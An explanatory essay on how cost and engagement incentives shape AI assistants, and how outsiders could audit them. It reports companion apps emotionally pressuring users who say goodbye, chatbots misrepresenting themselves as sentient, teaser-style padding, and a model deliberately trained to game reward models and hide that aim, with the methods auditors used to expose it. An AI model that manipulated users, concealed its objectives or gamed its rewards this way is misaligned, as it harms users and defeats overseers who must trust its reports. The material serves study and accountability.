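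Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, but did not say what caused it. Outside experts guessed that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following a hidden system prompt or reacting to a conversation near the maximum length it can handle. Whatever the cause, the advice encouraged people who were in the middle of a problem to stop too early.

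### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People use companion apps for friendship, romance or emotional support, and many of these apps try to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

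The researchers then tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. PolyBuzz answered the goodbye with emotional pressure in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. These five averaged 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did this.

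To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, which used a slightly different neutral reply, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

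| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It did not make people more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked only cancellations might see no problem with it. Curiosity explained the extra messages when the companion hinted at something more, and anger contributed in all five groups. Enjoyment did not explain them. The researchers also read a sample of the continued conversations, in which about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving.

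Pressing people to stay adds to an app's computing bill, so saving money on computing cannot be the reason for it. A wish to keep customers is more plausible, since all five apps that applied pressure sold premium features, while Flourish, which applied none, did not. But Chai, which shows ads, had the lowest rate of the five, and Replika, which doesn't, had more than twice that rate. Some apps also let users create characters, and a character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way. The study shows what the apps do and how people react, but it doesn't include the companies' instructions or training targets.

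A company that judged its chatbot by the length of conversations could encourage worse behaviour than trying to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot may have written more anyway.

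### Offers at the end of a reply

General assistants invite another message more gently, often by offering further help. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations. In WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025, one of the largest groups was questions that kept the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

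The researchers also showed 50 people three replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question and a question meant to provoke thought. They most often preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the thought-provoking question as the one that would make them want to continue. A company that measured success by the number of further messages could therefore choose a reply that people like less.

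OpenAI has tried to correct both abrupt endings and excessive invitations. In its release notes for 3 March 2026, it said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends". Two days later it promised that GPT-5.4 would do what people asked "with less back and forth". On 16 March it updated GPT-5.3 Instant again to reduce teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". Like the companion apps' most effective tactic, these teasers hint at something the user hasn't heard yet. Reducing dead ends may have produced more teasers, but OpenAI doesn't explain where they came from.

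*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists excessive follow-up questions as a manipulative design, which it calls "interaction padding", and suggests that they may serve to sell tokens or retain users. They can also save the provider money. Suppose again that reading a token costs 1 unit and writing one costs 5, and that the conversation so far contains 4,000 tokens. Adding 400 tokens of detail now would cost 2,000 units, while a 20-token offer to provide it would cost 100. If the user accepts, the extra turn costs another 2,400 units, with cached history at a tenth of the normal price. The offer is cheaper on average unless more than about 79 percent of users accept it, or about 32 percent without caching.

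A closing offer may be meant to keep the user talking, or to avoid writing something most users will never request. Many users may also find it helpful, so the offer is poor evidence of either motive.

At least one development team set out to lengthen conversations. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose developers measured success by the average number of exchanges per session. They tested a version that asked customers more about what they wanted before recommending products, and its conversations were longer. The developers argued that this would improve recommendations but did not expect it to affect sales directly, so the longer conversations are weak evidence that customers were better served.

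### What another message is worth

On a flat subscription, each extra message costs the provider money, but so does losing the customer. Suppose someone pays $20 a month, sends 300 messages that cost 2 cents each to answer, and stays for a year on average. The provider makes $14 a month, or $168 over the year. If an unwelcoming assistant led the customer to send a tenth fewer messages, the provider would save 60 cents a month. But it would earn less overall if the assistant's manner also raised the monthly chance of cancellation by more than about 0.36 percentage points.

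Suppose a hypothetical subscriber sends 1,500 messages a month and costs $30 to serve, so the provider would be better off without them. Training the assistant to be unwelcoming would also affect profitable customers. A usage limit is a better way to control costs because it restrains only heavy users. A subscription business might therefore want some people to write less and still have little reason to make its assistant unfriendly.

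When customers pay by the token, each further message normally earns money directly. Advertising can make further messages profitable even when the user pays nothing. In January 2026 OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," in principles quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Reece replied that a company that earns money from ads finds it hard not to aim for more ads.

A company's temptation to have its chatbot invite another message depends on the price of an ad and the cost of a reply. In March 2026, the advertising platform StackAdapt offered ChatGPT ads for as little as $15 per thousand views, according to a leaked sales document described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. At that price, one view is worth 1.5 cents. At the list price of Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model, writing 400 tokens costs 0.02 cents. Reading 4,000 tokens of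 history at a fifth of the price per token adds 0.04 cents, so one ad view would pay for about 25 such replies. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the same reply would cost 4.8 cents, more than the value of three ad views.

Advertising thus favours long conversations with cheap models. The incentive is weaker when advertisers pay only for clicks, an option that OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* announced alongside payment by views. Another message then earns money only if it leads to a click, and a single relevant answer may be enough to get one. No published evidence shows that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations for the sake of ads. The March update that reduced teasers came after the ad test had begun, which is some evidence that OpenAI has not done so.

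### How often people write again

The number of further messages is hard to interpret. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an assistant for shopping advice. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase and may have bought something, given up or gone elsewhere. Five of these 49 conversations contained more than one message from the user but no follow-up about the purchase, so counting every message would have overstated interest in the advice.

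Longer waits make people slightly less likely to send another message. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put the same question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1 percent of conversations. When answers took twice as long as usual for their model and length, that share fell by about 1.3 percentage points, mostly among the slowest fifth of conversations. The effect was similar, though less precisely measured, when the researchers used only delays caused by heavy traffic.

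In WildChat, users wrote again after 17.6 percent of first replies and 73.5 percent of later ones. They too were less likely to continue when traffic had slowed the reply. This fits the report that slow reasoning replies had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. A provider that saves money on chips can therefore receive fewer questions even if its assistant's answers stay the same.

None of these studies isolates a cost objective as the reason an assistant discourages or invites another message. The closest to a test is compar:IA's attempt to save money. From March 2026, the site stored some answers. When a visitor repeated an earlier question, the site randomly either reused a stored answer or generated a new one. Stored answers appeared almost at once, while new ones appeared gradually as the model wrote them.

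Visitors judged the stored answers much more harshly. The same text won 57 percent of decisive votes when it was new and 29 percent when the site reused it. But the share of visitors who asked a second question did not change detectably, with an estimated rise of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 8.8 percent (95 percent interval: −0.3 to 1.9 points). The experiment tested a cheaper way of delivering answers, not the effect of training or instructing a model to save money.

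## Rules and tests that could expose a cost objective

Users learned of most of the changes described so far from release notes or from explanations that followed complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published general rules for how their assistants should behave. Outsiders can compare an assistant's conduct with these rules, though the rules only partly cover cost.

### OpenAI's rules on revenue, engagement and length

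OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Nothing can override a root rule, not even a system message from OpenAI, while even a hint in the conversation can override a guideline.

One root rule, headed "No other objectives", forbids the model from pursuing goals that do not follow from the Spec or the model's instructions. Examples of forbidden goals include revenue or upselling for OpenAI and accumulating computing power. In a sample conversation, a free user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

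The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covered length in a guideline. Under it, the model should take on laborious tasks without complaint and prefer a finished email or working code to a partial draft. It should also avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and the money of developers who pay by the token. OpenAI did not list its own computing costs among the reasons to be brief. If a file was too long for one reply, the model should send the first part and offer to continue. Abbreviating the file counted as a violation, so the "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023 would have broken this rule.

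Under the same edition, the model should not try to wrap up a conversation before the user does, and it should ask questions to serve the user's goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going".

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which collects such notices. The older rules on length and endings may therefore no longer apply.

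### Gaps in the promises

A model that set out on its own to save OpenAI money would break the root rule, because the rule's list of forbidden goals only gives examples. But if a system message from OpenAI tells the model to be brief, the model is following an instruction. OpenAI can also put a length penalty in the reward, which may teach the model to be brief without giving it a goal of saving money.

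The promise about revenue does not quite cover cost cutting either. If a company earns $100 and spends $70 on computing, cutting that to $60 raises its margin from 30 to 40 percent and leaves revenue unchanged. The promise to optimise for users' benefit rules out savings that leave users worse off. It seems to permit savings that do them no harm, which is reasonable, but OpenAI alone judges whether a saving harms users.

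The rules also do not clearly entitle users to be told about a cost objective. The Spec forbids the model to pursue goals covertly without "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level", and that level can be OpenAI's own. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also commits to further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour "in significant ways", for example through system messages, but it does not define "significant". It encourages outside operators to follow the same principle but does not require it.

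Asking the assistant whether it has instructions to save money proves little. OpenAI wants its models to protect instructions explicitly marked confidential, and it ranks even an outright lie as a better outcome than revealing them. The model is not allowed to lie about unmarked instructions, but a user cannot tell whether its instructions are marked.

OpenAI also says that the Spec does not fully describe its training or cover every internal policy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* objects that a company that publishes its full rules today could start keeping the real ones secret next year without breaking any commitment, unless it has promised not to. Even when a company is sincere about its rules, its models do not always follow them. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

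Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Anthropic addresses effort more directly than OpenAI does. Claude may decline a task, but it should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, or secretly withhold effort.

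These rules govern Claude's own choices. If Anthropic lowers the default effort, Claude can honestly do its best at the lower setting without breaking any of them, even though the user gets less. Outsiders can at least inspect some of Anthropic's instructions, because it publishes system prompts, whereas other laboratories keep theirs private, according to Lawfare.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

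If the published rules don't show whether a model has a cost objective, investigators can examine the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works by giving a model a secret aim and asking teams who did not know the aim to find it.

The researchers began with a list of 52 invented flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit most of them. The finished model also exploited flaws it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal this aim when asked.

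Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer could, and it failed.

The successful teams combined several methods. They gave the model unusual prompts and noted odd behaviour. They searched the training data, where the synthetic documents revealed the flaws. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features that researchers can label by looking at the texts that activate them. Investigators used the features linked to reward models and their biases to decide what to search for in the data.

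In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer compared eight techniques. One of the simplest was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to keep its secret only when writing as the assistant, and it revealed it when writing as the user.

This suggests that inspectors with full access can find a hidden objective and that customers may not be able to, though four teams are a small sample. A real cost objective could be harder to find by these methods than the planted one. The planted aim had left thousands of words about reward models in the training data, while a length penalty can be one line of code that never appears in any text the model reads. The model might learn to be brief without representing cost internally. An auditor who could read the reward code would find the penalty quickly, so the company's records may be more useful than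 its model for detecting a cost objective.

### Auditing by AI agents

Human audits are slow, so researchers have since tried to automate them. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found its planted aim in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42 percent.

*AuditBench* (2026) broadened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not reveal when asked. An investigating agent did best with tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than those that learned it from examples of the behaviour.

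That last result matters for cost because a model trained with a length penalty learns from scores on its own replies, not from documents about saving money. None of the 14 behaviours was a wish to save computation, so the benchmark does not directly estimate how often an agent would find one. The success of varied prompts is still encouraging for outsiders, who can send prompts without special access. In half of their trials, they could tell an assistant that computing is free, then compare how much work it does with and without that statement. A difference would show that the assistant responds to stated cost, but would not show who trained it to do so.

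### Repeating the same tasks

The basic way for outsiders to check whether a model has quietly changed is to save a set of tasks and run them again later. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its code that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 percent. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version added around its code, which a person could easily delete. A repeated test can detect a real change and still mislead people about what has become worse.

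A tester looking for rationing at busy hours should send the same prompts at random times of day for several weeks. The Claude Code logs discussed earlier could not show whether such rationing happens. Even a clear drop in quality at busy hours would not establish a motive. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed a spell of poor answers on bugs. One bug, which a tester could easily have mistaken for rationing, sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

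In principle, a tester can simply send identical prompts from free and paid accounts and compare length, accuracy and the number of follow-ups needed. OpenAI provided an obvious case for this test on 29 October 2026. Releasebot reproduces a notice that GPT-6 would give more concise and less flattering replies to Free and Go users and to people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got the change only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limits. A cost objective would produce shorter replies for the people who pay least, but OpenAI gave no reason for the change, and the affected models may simply have been wordier. Testers have to work by hand or seek permission, because OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of output.

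### Checking which model answered

A provider or reseller can also save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for this by comparing replies from commercial services with replies from reference copies of the same open models. If both come from the same model, the two sets of replies should differ only by chance. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies whose distribution differed from that of the reference. Some of the 11 may have compressed the model to save memory, which can be harmless, and the test does not measure whether the replies were worse.

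Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6. They can compare today's replies with saved ones and find that something changed, but not what. Different versions can also share a name, so someone comparing products that list the same model may be testing two different ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT received new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, while OpenAI's Codex and Work tools kept the July versions under the same names.

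Removing lines from a system prompt one at a time gives the clearest evidence of cause, but only someone who has the prompt can do it. If the prompt is published, an outsider can approximate the test by sending the same tasks to the model through the API, with and without a line that asks for brevity. This method can miss lines that do harm only in combination, and few testers would try all 780 possible pairs in a 40-line prompt.

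### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an assistant's success rate falls from 90 to 87 percent. A user who gave it ten tasks a week would see one failure in most weeks before and after. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a tester who uses different tasks in each period needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

tasks before the change and as many after it. With 200 in each period, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 15 percent. Anthropic's internal tests of its word limits may have run into this problem.

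Using the same tasks both times is more efficient, because only tasks whose result changes carry information. If 5 percent of tasks newly fail and 2 percent newly succeed, about 610 tasks are enough to detect the decline. A tester who checks every day at the 5 percent level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and on a forum with thousands of testers, someone will always have a chart that looks alarming by chance.

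Changes in length are much easier to detect than changes in quality. If replies average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, about 140 prompts in each period will usually be enough to detect a 20 percent cut. Outsiders can therefore show that an assistant's replies have become shorter long before they can show that the replies have become worse, so complaints about terseness will tend to come before evidence of harm.

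### Disclosure and control

The easiest remedy is for providers to state the default model and effort level on each plan, whether training penalised length, and when any of this changed. Moonshot and Cursor have already published their length penalties, and OpenAI and Anthropic announce many changes to defaults. A notice in the product when a change takes effect would reach more people than a release note.

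An effort setting lets users make the trade-off themselves. OpenAI has offered one for thinking time since September 2025 and promises "clear controls when there are meaningful tradeoffs". The setting helps only if its labels keep their meaning. When OpenAI mistakenly cut "Extended" thinking, the affected subscribers had no direct way to check for the change. OpenAI also says that thinking times are not comparable between models, so the same label can stand for less thinking after an upgrade. Showing the number of thinking tokens beside each reply would let users notice a cut, although fewer tokens do not always mean a worse answer.

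Neither remedy changes what a company rewards internally. If a company judged a team on cost per solved problem instead of cost per conversation, the team would gain nothing from users who give up, as long as it did not count their silence as success. This change is probably the most useful reform and the hardest to verify from outside. A provider could make it more credible by publishing how it decides that a problem is solved, along with the results of a follow-up survey that includes people who stopped writing.

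### What the law could require

Regulators have penalized companies in other industries for similar failures to disclose. The US Federal Trade Commission accused AT&T of not adequately telling customers who had paid for unlimited data that it would slow their connections once they had used a certain amount in a month. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million and to disclose such restrictions prominently. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions for a flat fee has the same motive to give heavy users less.

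In 2020 France's consumer-protection authority fined Apple €25 million for not telling iPhone owners that software updates could slow down older phones. Apple said the slowdown prevented sudden shutdowns as batteries aged. The fine was for the omission, so the authority did not have to show that Apple wanted to sell more phones. With a similar approach to AI assistants, a regulator would not have to separate a wish to save money from a wish to be fast, which is the hardest part of most of these cases. It would only have to show that the company knew of a material reduction in service and did not disclose it.

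A material reduction in service would be harder to prove for AI assistants than it was for phones. Anyone can time a slow connection, but detecting a three-percentage-point fall in an assistant's success rate takes hundreds of tasks. Companies also seldom promise a particular depth of reasoning as plainly as AT&T promised unlimited data.

AI rules have mostly dealt with matters other than cost pressure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure does not cover how much effort the system is making. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. That inquiry concerned pressure to keep users talking, but an investigator could ask much the same questions about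 pressure to stop early to save on inference.

### The case against telling everything

Providers have good reasons to keep some of this private. Reward formulas are valuable to competitors, and OpenAI gives competition as one reason for hiding its models' chains of thought. OpenAI leaves training details out of the Spec because they may change even when the intended behaviour does not. Companies also run many small experiments at once, and users would soon stop reading the notices if they got one for every adjustment. Users who knew they had the cheaper version might also judge its answers more harshly than they deserved.

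Disclosure could also mislead. A user who reads that training penalised length may conclude that the company is selling worse answers, when the penalty may only have removed repetition. A provider that discloses nothing avoids this suspicion, so a rule that applied only to candid providers would put them at a disadvantage.

These arguments justify keeping formulas and short experiments confidential. They are much weaker reasons for not disclosing that the default effort on a plan fell on a certain date, since this would tell rivals little they couldn't measure themselves. A provider could keep its formulas confidential but let an independent auditor read its rewards, prompts and launch criteria. The auditor would publish only whether they include a cost target and what the provider's own tests found about its effects. The auditor would still depend on the provider to hand over every relevant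 document, including the internal dashboards used to choose between versions of an assistant.
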